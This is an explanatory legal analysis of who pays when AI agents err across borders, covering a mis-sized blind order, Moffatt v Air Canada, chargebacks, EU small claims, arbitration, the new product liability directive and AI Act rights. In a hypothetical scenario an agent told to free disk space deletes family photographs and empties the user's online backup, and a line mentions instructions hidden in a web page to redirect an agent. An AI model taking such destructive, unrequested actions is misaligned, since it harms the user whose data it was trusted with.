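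If the agent had bought a ready-made blind from a shop that sells to Germany, Lena could have returned it. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, even if the shop calls them non-refundable. This right does not cover goods made to the customer's specifications.

### Whether the purchase binds the buyer

Lena never saw the workshop's website, so she might argue that she did not buy the blind. The most detailed international rules on this point are in the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a text that countries can copy into their own law. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in July 2024 and later published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It covers AI systems and simpler programs that form or perform contracts.

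Article 7 governs attribution, meaning whose action the software's output counts as. If the buyer and seller have agreed on a procedure for this, for example by accepting a platform's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide lists factors including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits from the action. The American company runs the software, but Lena set the task and the budget, and the blind was for her bedroom, so the order is attributed to her. This is true even if she did not know about each step, and even though the result was unexpected.

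Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the seller cannot rely on the order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected the agent's action and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. Lena might meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet because the workshop also makes wide blinds for offices and had no reason to suspect a mistake. If the agent had copied her words "bedroom window, 120 cm" into the comments box, the workshop should have noticed the mismatch, and Lena could probably have refused to pay.

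National law leads to a similar result. Under the common law of British Columbia, a court can refuse to enforce a contract against someone who was mistaken about its terms if the other side knew or should have known of the mistake. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2012 that a company's automated booking messages count as its own statements, so the order would probably count as Lena's. German law goes further than British Columbia's and lets people cancel a statement they made by mistake even if the other side didn't notice, provided they act promptly and pay the other side's wasted costs. It is unsettled whether an agent's error counts as its user's mistake. Even if it does, Lena would get back only €90 if the workshop spent €290 on making and shipping the blind.

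Some lawyers doubt that every agent's contract should bind its user. *Agentic commerce can the law of contract adapt*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. This argument would not help Lena, whose instruction was precise. It would also give careless users a better defence than careful ones, and sellers could not tell which orders were safe to fulfil. UNCITRAL considered a rule for working out a person's state of mind from how a system was designed and put into operation, much as Singapore's court had looked at the programmer's knowledge in *Quoine*. It dropped the idea and left the question to judges.

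Few courts are likely to apply the Model Law soon. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all states in December 2024, but UNCITRAL's September overview of adoptions does not include it (UNCITRAL, 2026). A country may have used the text without reporting it, but no enactment has been recorded, whereas more than 90 states have enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce. *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, describes a template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the newer texts, and notes that Canada has adopted none of the texts that followed the first. eTrade for all reports that UNCITRAL has decided to do further work on automated contracting, among other areas.

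The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* is a non-binding set of proposals for consumer purchases. It covers the design and supply of digital assistants, the contracts they make and their suppliers' liability to third parties. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling payment disputes, found that no law in force in the United States, the EU or Britain in November was written for purchases by agents. It expects the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act to be the first. Until then, general contract and consumer law applies.

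### Moffatt v Air Canada and the agent company

Since the workshop made what the agent ordered, Lena's better claim is against the American company. The Model Law does not affect such claims. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the ruling lawyers most often cite on a company's responsibility for its software, supports her, though it is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal about a website chatbot, not an AI agent.

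In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week. Air Canada refused, because another page on its website did not allow applications after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

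Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers did not have to check one page against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that causes a financial loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The decision came 15 months after Moffatt's first request. Moffatt had no lawyer, and the tribunal decided on written evidence alone.

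Lena could use the same argument against the American company. She relied on a message from its software confirming that it had ordered a 120 cm blind, so she missed the 24 hours in which she could have cancelled free of charge. The company could reply that its terms require users to check every order, but the tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada. However, *Moffatt* also makes it harder for Lena to blame the workshop, because if companies are responsible for the software that communicates for them, a buyer can expect to be responsible for the software that buys for her.

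The decision does not bind other courts, but courts elsewhere have reasoned similarly. Also in February 2024, a regional court in Kiel ruled against a German business-information portal whose software had wrongly reported that a company faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator could not excuse the error by blaming automation. No court appears to have decided yet who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. Newer lawsuits about shopping agents have mostly concerned other questions. In November 2025, for example, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in California over whether Perplexity's agent could enter Amazon's site without Amazon's permission.

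### Ways to recover the money

Lena can try several routes, one after another or together. The costs and times below are rough estimates for her €380 claim. Many American technology companies deal with European customers through an Irish subsidiary, and her chances depend heavily on whether this one does.

| Route | Cost | Time | Likely result | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the workshop | None | Days to weeks | Refusal or a small discount | The workshop made what the agent ordered |
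| Complaint to the agent company | None | Weeks | Credit or partial refund | The company judges its own mistake |
| Card chargeback | None | One to three months | Refusal, unless the card issuer covers agents' errors | Lena allowed the agent to pay |
| Mediation | None or a small fee | About three months | Possible settlement with an Irish subsidiary | The company can decline |
| European Small Claims Procedure | About €120, which the loser pays | Six months or more | Judgment against an Irish subsidiary | Unavailable in Leipzig against the American or Canadian company |
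| Ordinary lawsuit in Leipzig | About €120, plus translation if the defendant is abroad | A year or more | Judgment against the agent company | Enforcement in the United States |

#### Complaints and chargebacks

Lena should complain to both companies first, and keep copies of her instruction, the confirmation message and the order. The agent company may well refund her to keep her as a subscriber. It may also offer a voucher, as Air Canada offered Moffatt a C$200 coupon. Moffatt did not accept the coupon, so the tribunal did not deduct it from the damages. Lena should find out whether accepting a voucher would settle her whole claim.

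A chargeback reverses a card payment. The customer's bank takes the money back from the seller's bank under rules set by the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard. Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Rules* explains that the customer should contact the seller first and then her bank, which files the dispute under a code for the reason. The deadline is usually 120 days. Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026) reports Visa's figure of 106 million cases in 2025. Chargebacks suit small purchases abroad well because they are free for the customer and work across borders without a court.

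The reason codes do not fit Lena's case. Nobody stole her card, and the workshop delivered what the order form specified. The Green Sheet's *Why agentic commerce is creating a new category of dispute* (2026) describes the same gap, in which an agent may stay within its authority and still buy something the customer did not want. A bank that treats the purchase as authorised will probably reject the dispute. If the bank does file it, the workshop can respond by producing the order form.

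The other difficulty is evidence. According to *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from the web-agent company TinyFish, Visa requires a record of the customer's payment instructions and storage of order confirmations for 120 days. These records would show Lena's €400 limit and the order for a 120-inch blind, but they would not have to include her request for 120 cm or show how the agent turned it into inches.

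The card networks are expanding agent payments anyway. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's new framework for these purchases to 18 April, and Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were making live purchases from independent shops across Europe. American Express has done the most to protect customers. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that it has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network. If Lena had paid with an American Express card, her agent was registered and the promise extends to German customers, this would be her quickest way to recover the full €380.

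EU payments law also gives customers a right to a refund from their bank, but only for payments they did not authorise, and the bank has to prove authorisation. Suppose the agent had spent €900 despite the €400 limit. If Lena had set the limit with her bank, the bank should have blocked the payment. If she had only typed it into her instructions to the agent, neither the bank nor the workshop could have seen it, and her case for a refund would be much harder to argue.

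#### Mediation and the European Consumer Centres

Every EU country, along with Norway and Iceland, has a European Consumer Centre that gives consumers free help in disputes with businesses in the other member countries. The German centre, in Kehl, would pass Lena's complaint to its counterpart in the seller's country, which would contact the seller and try to arrange a settlement. The centres cannot order anyone to pay. They have no counterpart in Canada or the United States, but the network could take up her complaint against an Irish subsidiary.

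If the centres cannot resolve the dispute, a mediation body or ombudsman may help. EU countries must ensure that these bodies exist for consumer disputes, and the bodies normally have to finish within 90 days. In most sectors the business can refuse to take part. Under a revision that the EU agreed in 2025, businesses will have to reply when a mediation body asks whether they will participate. Businesses outside the EU that sell to consumers there will also be able to take part, but they will not have to.

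Until 2025 the European Commission ran an online platform that forwarded consumers' complaints to businesses and mediation bodies. It stopped taking complaints that March and closed on 20 July, because businesses rarely responded and only about 200 cases a year reached a mediation body's decision. No equivalent replaced it. The Commission now has a website that directs people to a suitable mediation body or consumer centre, but they have to submit the complaint themselves.

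#### The European Small Claims Procedure

The European Small Claims Procedure covers cross-border claims of up to €5,000. The claimant fills in a standard form and needs no lawyer, and the court normally decides from written documents. The defendant has 30 days to reply. Courts in every EU country except Denmark use it, and a judgment from one country is enforceable in the others without a separate recognition procedure.

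The procedure covers only cross-border cases, in which at least one party lives or is based in an EU country other than the one where the court sits. Lena could not use it to sue the Canadian workshop or the American company in Leipzig, because she lives in Germany and they are based outside the EU. She could use it against an Irish subsidiary and ask the Irish authorities to enforce the judgment, but she may still have to find the company's bank account and pay for enforcement in Ireland.

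#### A lawsuit at home

EU rules on jurisdiction and applicable law favour consumers. Under Brussels I Recast, a consumer can sue a business in her home court if the business directs its activities to her country and the contract falls within those activities. This applies even if the business is outside the EU and its terms send all disputes to a court in California. Rome I uses the same test for applicable law. The terms can choose Californian law, but a consumer living in Germany keeps the protection of German rules that contracts cannot exclude.

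In *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that the accessibility of a business's website in a country is not enough to show that the business directs its activities there. Signs that it does include foreign currencies, a choice of languages, international phone codes and paid advertising aimed at the country. The Canadian workshop's website is in English, with prices in Canadian dollars. Its worldwide shipping might help Lena, but she could easily lose on this point. Shopping agents make the problem more common because they search the world for the best offer and may buy from sellers who have never tried to attract customers in the user's country.

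Suing the workshop would be a poor choice anyway. Canadian courts are fairly willing to enforce foreign judgments in cases with a real connection to the foreign country, but a Canadian lawyer would cost more than the blind. Lena could instead try the tribunal that heard Moffatt's claim, which works online and charged C$125, but her claim would still be weak because the workshop had done nothing wrong.

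The American company directs its business to Germany by selling subscriptions there, so Lena could sue it in the local court in Leipzig, without a lawyer. She would argue that it had promised a service that follows her instructions and had not provided one. She has her request and the agent's confirmation as evidence, unlike the carpenter in Uruguay, who had no record of what the debt-collection agent had done. Under German contract law, a business that breaches its duties must prove that it was not at fault. German law also restricts standard terms that exclude liability for the main purpose of the contract, so a clause making users responsible for everything the agent does would probably not be a complete defence.

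She would therefore have a good chance of winning €380, interest and her court costs. If the defendant is an Irish subsidiary, she can enforce the judgment in Ireland. If it is the American parent, she would have to ask a court in its home state to recognise the judgment. Many states allow this for sums of money, but she would need an American lawyer. The company might pay anyway to avoid publicity in a market where it wants to grow.

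### Consumer authorities and representative actions

A mistake that costs one person €380 may cost thousands of other users similar amounts. EU consumer authorities handle such cases through a cooperation network that can investigate a business in several countries at once. Under rules in force since 2020, each authority can make test purchases, demand information from other authorities, order the removal of online content and impose fines. For a practice that harms consumers across the EU, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the business's turnover in the countries concerned.

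In May 2025 the network told Shein, a fashion retailer founded in China, to correct false discounts and misleading information about returns and refunds. Similar action against the agent company could force it to fix the unit error or warn users about it. The authorities do not decide individual complaints, but a company can offer to compensate customers when it settles with the authorities.

Outside the EU, cooperation is looser. Authorities in more than 60 countries belong to the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network, whose website, econsumer.gov, collects complaints about foreign businesses and passes them to investigators but does not resolve them. In the United States, the SAFE WEB Act of 2006 allows the Federal Trade Commission to act against American companies that deceive foreign consumers and to share evidence with foreign agencies. The Act expires in 2027 unless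 Congress renews it. One wrong order would not be enough for the commission to act, because it would have to show an unfair or deceptive practice, such as a company advertising an agent as reliable when it knew that the agent confused units.

EU consumer associations can also sue on behalf of a group. Since June 2023, the Representative Actions Directive has required every member state to let approved organisations seek both orders to stop a practice and remedies such as compensation. An organisation approved in one country for cross-border cases can sue in another. If the unit error had cost 2,000 German subscribers an average of €150 each, their combined loss would be €300,000, enough to justify a lawsuit that none of them would bring alone.

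Lena would have to register for a German action, which needs at least 50 affected consumers, whereas Dutch residents are included automatically in the collective action over Uber drivers' pay. An association would also find it harder than Lena to sue in Germany. In a 2018 case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Facebook, the Court of Justice held that a consumer cannot use the home-court rule for claims that other consumers have transferred to him. A German association would therefore need another legal basis for suing in Germany, perhaps that the company provided its service there. Otherwise it would have to sue in Ireland, where the law still largely forbids outside investors from funding lawsuits.

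### The same purchase under an arbitration clause

A customer in Texas who lost the same amount through the same agent might have to take the dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court, because American companies often include an arbitration clause in their terms. Arbitrators usually hear these disputes one customer at a time. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes arbitration clauses enforceable in most cases. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that California could not refuse to enforce a clause that barred them from a class action, the American form of collective action.

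Arbitration is not necessarily worse for one person with a good claim. The American Arbitration Association charges consumers a filing fee of about $225 and the company a larger one, so a company may prefer to refund the money. Many clauses also let customers go to a small-claims court. But the consumer's fee would be more than half of what the Texan had lost, and an arbitrator's decision is hard to appeal. It also need not be public, so other users might never learn that the agent had the same fault.

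Customers have used the arbitration fees that companies must pay to put pressure on them, by filing thousands of claims at once. In 2022 a New York court refused to let Uber avoid about $91 million in arbitration fees for some 31,000 claims over delivery charges. Some companies have since dropped their arbitration clauses, and others have rewritten theirs to make claimants proceed in batches.

An arbitrator's award can also be easier to enforce abroad than a court judgment. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in member states must generally enforce arbitration awards from other members. According to UNCITRAL's overview, almost every country is a party, including Canada, Germany and the United States. If the workshop's terms contained an arbitration clause, the Texan could ask a Canadian court to enforce an award against it. No treaty provides for enforcing Lena's German judgment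 in Canada. The Texan would still need a claim that the workshop had done something wrong.

The agent may have accepted an arbitration clause for its user without the user seeing it. If a court attributes the order to the user, the seller will argue that the user is also bound by the terms. An American court would probably ask whether the user had enough notice of the terms, and it is not settled whether notice to the agent is enough. In Germany the seller's argument should fail, because an arbitration agreement with a consumer must be in a separate document that the consumer has personally signed. Under EU law, terms that confine consumers to arbitration may also be unfair. In *Mostaza Claro* (2006), the Court of Justice held that a court asked to set aside an award must consider whether the arbitration clause is unfair, even if the consumer never raised the issue during the arbitration.

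Some courts outside Europe also refuse to enforce the harshest clauses. Uber's contract with David Heller, who delivered food in Ontario, required him to arbitrate in the Netherlands and pay about US$14,500 in advance, close to what he earned in a year. In *Uber v. Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada held the clause invalid because he had no power to negotiate it and could not realistically have used it.

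## The EU product liability law and the AI Act's rights for affected people

Lena's claim over the blind rested on her contract with the agent company. Product liability law requires neither a contract nor proof of carelessness, and a new EU directive, which each member state has to write into its own legislation, extends it to AI agents from 9 December 2026. The directive would not have helped Lena, because it compensates people for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, and she lost only money. The EU's AI Act gives people whom an AI system has wrongly turned down for a job or a loan the right to complain and the right to an explanation, but neither right brings them compensation.

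### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive that defined products as movable things. Lawyers argued for years over whether this included software. According to Fossati's *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU*, some scholars thought the old rules covered an AI system only if it was built into hardware. The new definition expressly includes software. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* ("new product liability", 2026), this applies whether the software runs on a person's own device or as a cloud service. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

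Information is still not a product under EU product liability law. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The developer of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice may try the same defence. It would be hard to use for an agent that deletes a folder, because the agent causes the harm without anyone having to read and follow advice.

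A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people could be expected to use it and whether it can keep learning after its release. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the product was sound when it was released, but a software developer cannot use this defence if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, while the software was under its control.

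In most countries, developers also have a defence if they can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Agents often surprise the people who built them, so developers will probably rely on this defence. But it is not enough for a developer to show that it did not know about the defect, and the incidents of 2026 make it harder to prove that nobody could have discovered it.

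### Deleted photographs

Suppose a developer in Seoul with no office in the EU releases a general-purpose agent in January 2027 and sells it on a website in Lithuanian, with prices in euros. Ieva, who lives in Vilnius, buys it and asks it to free some space on her laptop. The agent deletes a folder with ten years of family photographs, then empties the online backup, which it could also access. A data-recovery firm charges her €900 and recovers half of the photographs.

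Article 6 of the directive covers only three types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes.

Ieva's photographs are private data, so her claim fits the product liability law. *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026) ("Has a software update wiped your photos?"), a Dutch news article on the new rules from Welingelichte Kringen, also uses an app that empties a photo library as an example. Ieva can recover the €900. The lost half of the pictures has no market price, so any further compensation depends on whether Lithuanian law covers non-financial loss of this kind. If the backup had survived, she could have restored the pictures free of charge and would have had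 little to claim.

The directive would not apply if Ieva were a wedding photographer and the folder held her clients' pictures. Its wording is also stricter for data than for property, so she could claim for a ruined laptop that she used partly for work, but perhaps not for a spreadsheet that combined her household and business accounts.

The Seoul company cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability. It also cannot reduce what it owes on the grounds that a third party contributed to the damage, such as a criminal who hid instructions to the agent in a web page. It may owe less if Ieva was also at fault, for instance if she ignored a clear warning before the agent emptied the backup.

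### A rejected job application

Now suppose an employer in Vilnius uses the same agent to sort job applications. The agent fails to recognise Ieva's foreign degree and rejects her for a job that pays €2,000 a month. The agent has again made a mistake, and the loss is larger than the €900, but Ieva has suffered no injury and lost no property or data, and the directive does not cover financial loss alone. Its preamble also rules out claims based only on discrimination or a breach of privacy, so she would still have no claim under the directive if the agent had rejected her because of her age.

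She might have a claim if the rejection caused diagnosed depression, but she would still have to persuade the court that the safety people can expect from software includes fair treatment of job applicants.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive bans contract terms that exclude liability, but only for claims it covers, so the ban would not affect a clause like JPMorgan's. The directive would also not cover the carpenter in Uruguay whose customers cancelled their orders. Hugging Face and Services Australia would not be covered either, because the directive compensates only damage suffered by human beings.

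Ieva would have to rely on other laws. If the agent rejected her without meaningful human involvement, she could use Article 22 of the GDPR, as the Uber drivers did. She could also sue the employer for discrimination if she could show facts that suggest it. In *Meister* (2012), a Russian-born software engineer twice failed to get an interview with a German company. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to know whom the company had hired, but that a national court could weigh the company's refusal to tell her anything when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

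### Who has to pay

Liability falls first on the manufacturer, which for an agent is normally its developer. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on somebody else's agent, or if it substantially modifies an agent outside the developer's control and then sells it or puts it into service. A deployer that only uses an agent does not count as a manufacturer. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, Article 8 makes other businesses liable too.

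| Business | When it is liable | If a foreign developer sells the agent online |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Always | The developer, but it is abroad |
| Maker of a defective component | If the manufacturer included the component or agreed to it | Possibly the company that built the underlying AI model |
| Importer | If the manufacturer is outside the EU | Nobody, unless another company brings the agent to the EU market |
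| Authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU | Only if the developer has appointed one |
| Fulfilment company, which stores and ships goods | If the EU has no importer or representative | Nobody, because there is nothing to ship |
| Distributor | If it fails for a month to tell the victim who in the EU is liable or who supplied it | Possibly an app store |
| Online platform | As for a distributor, if it appears to consumers to be the seller | Possibly an app store |

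The manufacturer, the component maker, the importer and the representative can all be liable at once. A victim can demand the full amount from any of them, and that business can then recover shares from the others. The remaining businesses are liable only as fallbacks.

The directive clearly improves on data-protection law by making the representative liable, so Ieva could sue the representative for the damage, unlike the claimant in *Rondon*. The directive does not require anyone to appoint a representative, but the AI Act's duty to appoint one covers suppliers of both general-purpose AI models and high-risk systems, and a representative appointed under the Act seems to fit the directive's definition.

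The fallbacks work better for physical products than for software. An app store might fill the gap. If it counts as a distributor, it could not avoid liability just by naming the company in Seoul, because the business it names must be either in the EU or the store's own supplier. App stores will probably argue that they are platforms, which are liable only if a typical consumer would think that the store itself, or someone under its control, was the seller.

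### Evidence and presumptions

Ieva still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's log. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form she can understand, which matters if the log runs to thousands of lines.

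If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective. This may be the directive's most useful rule for cross-border claims, because a court in Vilnius cannot seize a log in Seoul but can apply the presumption without help from abroad.

The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, or that the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Fossati reads these rules as including the AI Act's requirements, so a breach of the Act could help a claimant win compensation that the Act itself does not offer. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

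Ieva would argue that emptying a backup to free space on a laptop is an obvious malfunction. The developer might reply that Ieva had allowed the agent to delete files. If the agent's complexity still made proof excessively difficult after disclosure, Article 10(4) would require her to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, was likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

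A claimant has three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

### Which countries have passed their laws

The directive covers products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to older ones. This may cause disputes over software that changes constantly. According to the directive's preamble, an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release when it is made, but developers and claimants will disagree about which updates are substantial.

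*EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an August survey by the law firm Reed Smith, lists three countries that had finished putting the directive into national law: Hungary in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since become at least the fourth to finish. Januschewsky reports that its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Other countries may have followed, since the Dutch and Slovak bills were well advanced in August. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

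If a country is late in transposing the directive, a claimant there normally cannot rely on it against a private company, because directives bind states. Someone in Seville who lost photographs as Ieva did would have to sue under Spain's existing law and ask the court to interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible. If that failed, they could in principle sue the Spanish state for the loss caused by its delay.

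National laws will also differ, although the directive is meant to harmonise them. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Finland's draft omits the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect and rules out fines against a party that refuses to disclose evidence. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts seem to make Article 10(4) easier to use, which may conflict with the directive. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* ("new product liability law"), expects the practical effect on faulty apps to become clear only with the first court rulings.

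### Which court, and which law, when the developer is abroad

Fossati focuses mainly on a mismatch between the two EU laws. Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to a developer or deployer outside the EU if the developer places the system on the EU market or someone uses its output in the EU. The directive has no such rule, so Ieva can use it only if a court has jurisdiction over her claim and then finds that the law of an EU country applies.

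If the defendant is based in the EU, Brussels I Recast lets the claimant sue in the defendant's home country or where the harmful event happened. In *Bier* (1976), a case about a French mine whose salt polluted the Rhine and damaged a Dutch plant nursery, the Court of Justice held that the claimant can sue either where the cause arose or where the damage occurred. For products, the Court held in *Kainz* (2014) that the cause arises where the manufacturer made the product. An Austrian who fell off a defective German bicycle therefore could not rely on having bought it in Austria to sue there.

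These places are hard to identify when the product is an AI agent. Fossati suggests that an AI system might be "made" where its algorithm was developed, where the software was produced or where a company installed it in a device. The place of damage is also unclear. Ieva's laptop is in Vilnius, but her backup may have been on a server in Dublin, and it can be impossible to trace where a user first opened a piece of software. The Court of Justice has also used the place of purchase, in a case about Volkswagen cars with software that falsified emissions data, but many AI tools are free.

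Brussels I Recast generally does not cover claims outside a contract against a company in Seoul, so the court applies its own country's jurisdiction rules. This does not always make a claim harder. People who live in France, for example, can use a French Civil Code rule to sue foreign defendants there even if the dispute has no other link with France. Because Ieva bought the agent from the company, she may also be able to use the consumer rule that would let Lena sue at home. A friend whose files the agent deleted from a shared folder would have no contract with the company and would depend on Lithuania's own jurisdiction rules. If the agent has an importer or representative in the EU, the friend could sue that business under Brussels I Recast instead.

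The larger disadvantage is that a Korean court would decide under Korean law whether to enforce a Lithuanian judgment. South Korea has not joined the Hague Judgments Convention, and the Convention's rule on harm outside a contract would not cover deleted files even if it had.

The EU's rules on applicable law already favour the claimant. Under Rome II, the EU regulation on harm outside a contract, a special rule for products points first to the law of the country where the injured person lived when the damage occurred, then to that of the country where they acquired the product, and then to that of the country where the damage occurred. Each applies only if the product was on sale in that country. A defendant who could not reasonably have foreseen the product being sold there can ask for the law of its own country. Software that anyone can download is on sale almost everywhere, so Fossati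 expects this argument to fail in most cases. Lithuanian law, and with it the directive, would very probably apply to a claim by Ieva.

Seven EU countries (Croatia, Finland, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Spain) instead apply a 1973 Hague convention on product liability. Its definition of a product does not mention software, and scholars disagree about whether that definition covers AI. The difference would probably matter little to someone like Ieva, because the convention also applies the law of the country where a person lives, bought the product and suffered the damage.

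Rome II can also lead to the law of a non-EU country. If a French company's agent deletes the files of someone in Brazil who bought the agent there, the court will probably apply Brazilian law, and the directive will not apply even though the developer is European.

### Fossati's proposals

Fossati calls Rome II "too favorable to the injured party" for software sold online. He worries that developers will hesitate to offer their products if they can be held liable under the law of every country where a user lives. He first considers using the place where the damage had its most significant impact to determine both jurisdiction and applicable law, but objects that this test would give judges too much discretion.

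He prefers the place where the victim lives. This would produce one court and one law, while a test based on the defendant's location could point to several places when several companies helped build an agent. To protect developers, he would let them rely on their own country's law if they proved they had not intended to sell in the victim's country. Courts would assess that intent using the signs listed in *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof*, such as the language of the website.

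Fossati's exception would suit products that people buy for themselves. Ieva would keep Lithuanian law, because the website was in Lithuanian. The exception is less suitable for agents that cross borders while they work. The carpenter in Uruguay never bought the debt-collection agent, and its American developer may never have sought customers there. The developer could then rely on American law, even though a deployer in Singapore had sent the agent to act in Uruguay.

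His last proposal, for victims outside the EU, would make courts apply the national laws that carry out the directive, along with the AI Act, even when Rome II points to the law of a non-EU country. He bases this on a similar rule in the EU's 2024 directive on companies' human rights and environmental duties. EU legislators agreed in December 2025 to drop that rule, which makes them less likely to adopt one for AI.

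The European Commission was more cautious. It concluded in a January 2025 report on Rome II that "the time may not yet be ripe" for special rules on AI, because it was still unclear which rules were needed. Fossati finds this unsatisfactory, since the EU had just adopted new substantive rules for AI. The Commission's caution seems reasonable for applicable law, because Rome II usually applies the law of their own country to people in the EU. It is harder to defend for jurisdiction, because people in different member states have different chances of suing the same foreign developer.

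### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

Henckel (2023), in *Issues of conflicting laws*, found it curious that the draft AI Act gave individuals no rights. The final version includes two. Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has breached the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether products comply with safety law. The article does not require complainants to have suffered harm or to live in the EU. The carpenter could complain to the Portuguese authority about the debt-collection agent, but the authority could act only if the Act covered the agent's use.

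The authority must take a complaint into account in its work, but the AI Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data regulator must tell a complainant about progress within three months, and the complainant can go to court if it does not.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision.

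Article 86 applies even when a human made the final decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. Ieva could ask the employer why it rejected her even if a manager had approved the agent's list, but she could not use Article 86 to make the employer review the decision. The employer might argue that the agent was a general assistant and not a recruitment system, but this argument should fail because, under the Act, a company that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of the system's supplier.

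The right belongs to affected people in the EU, and deployers abroad can also owe it if someone uses the agent's output in the EU. Suppose an employer in London had rejected Ieva's application for a job she would have done from home in Vilnius. She would argue that the output took effect in Lithuania, the employer would argue that it had used the output in London, and the Act does not settle whether this counts as use in the EU.

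Articles 85 and 86 were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act that day. But amendments known as the AI omnibus, agreed in May 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machines. The postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so a deployer can argue that nobody can use Article 86 before December 2027. They also include the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, so until then Ieva might not know that one was involved in her case.

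### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with the job application. It would have covered claims based on fault, including claims for financial loss or discrimination where national law allowed them. The Commission published it in September 2022, together with its proposal for the new product liability rules, and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive because it expected no agreement.

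Fossati describes the proposed directive's two main provisions. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage, and in some cases would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. Ieva would still have had to prove that the employer or the developer was at fault, for example because the employer never checked how the agent treated foreign degrees. Without the directive, she must also prove that this failure caused the rejection, and whether she can obtain the evidence depends on Lithuanian procedure. The proposal would not have solved the cross-border problem, because it contained no rules on jurisdiction or applicable law.

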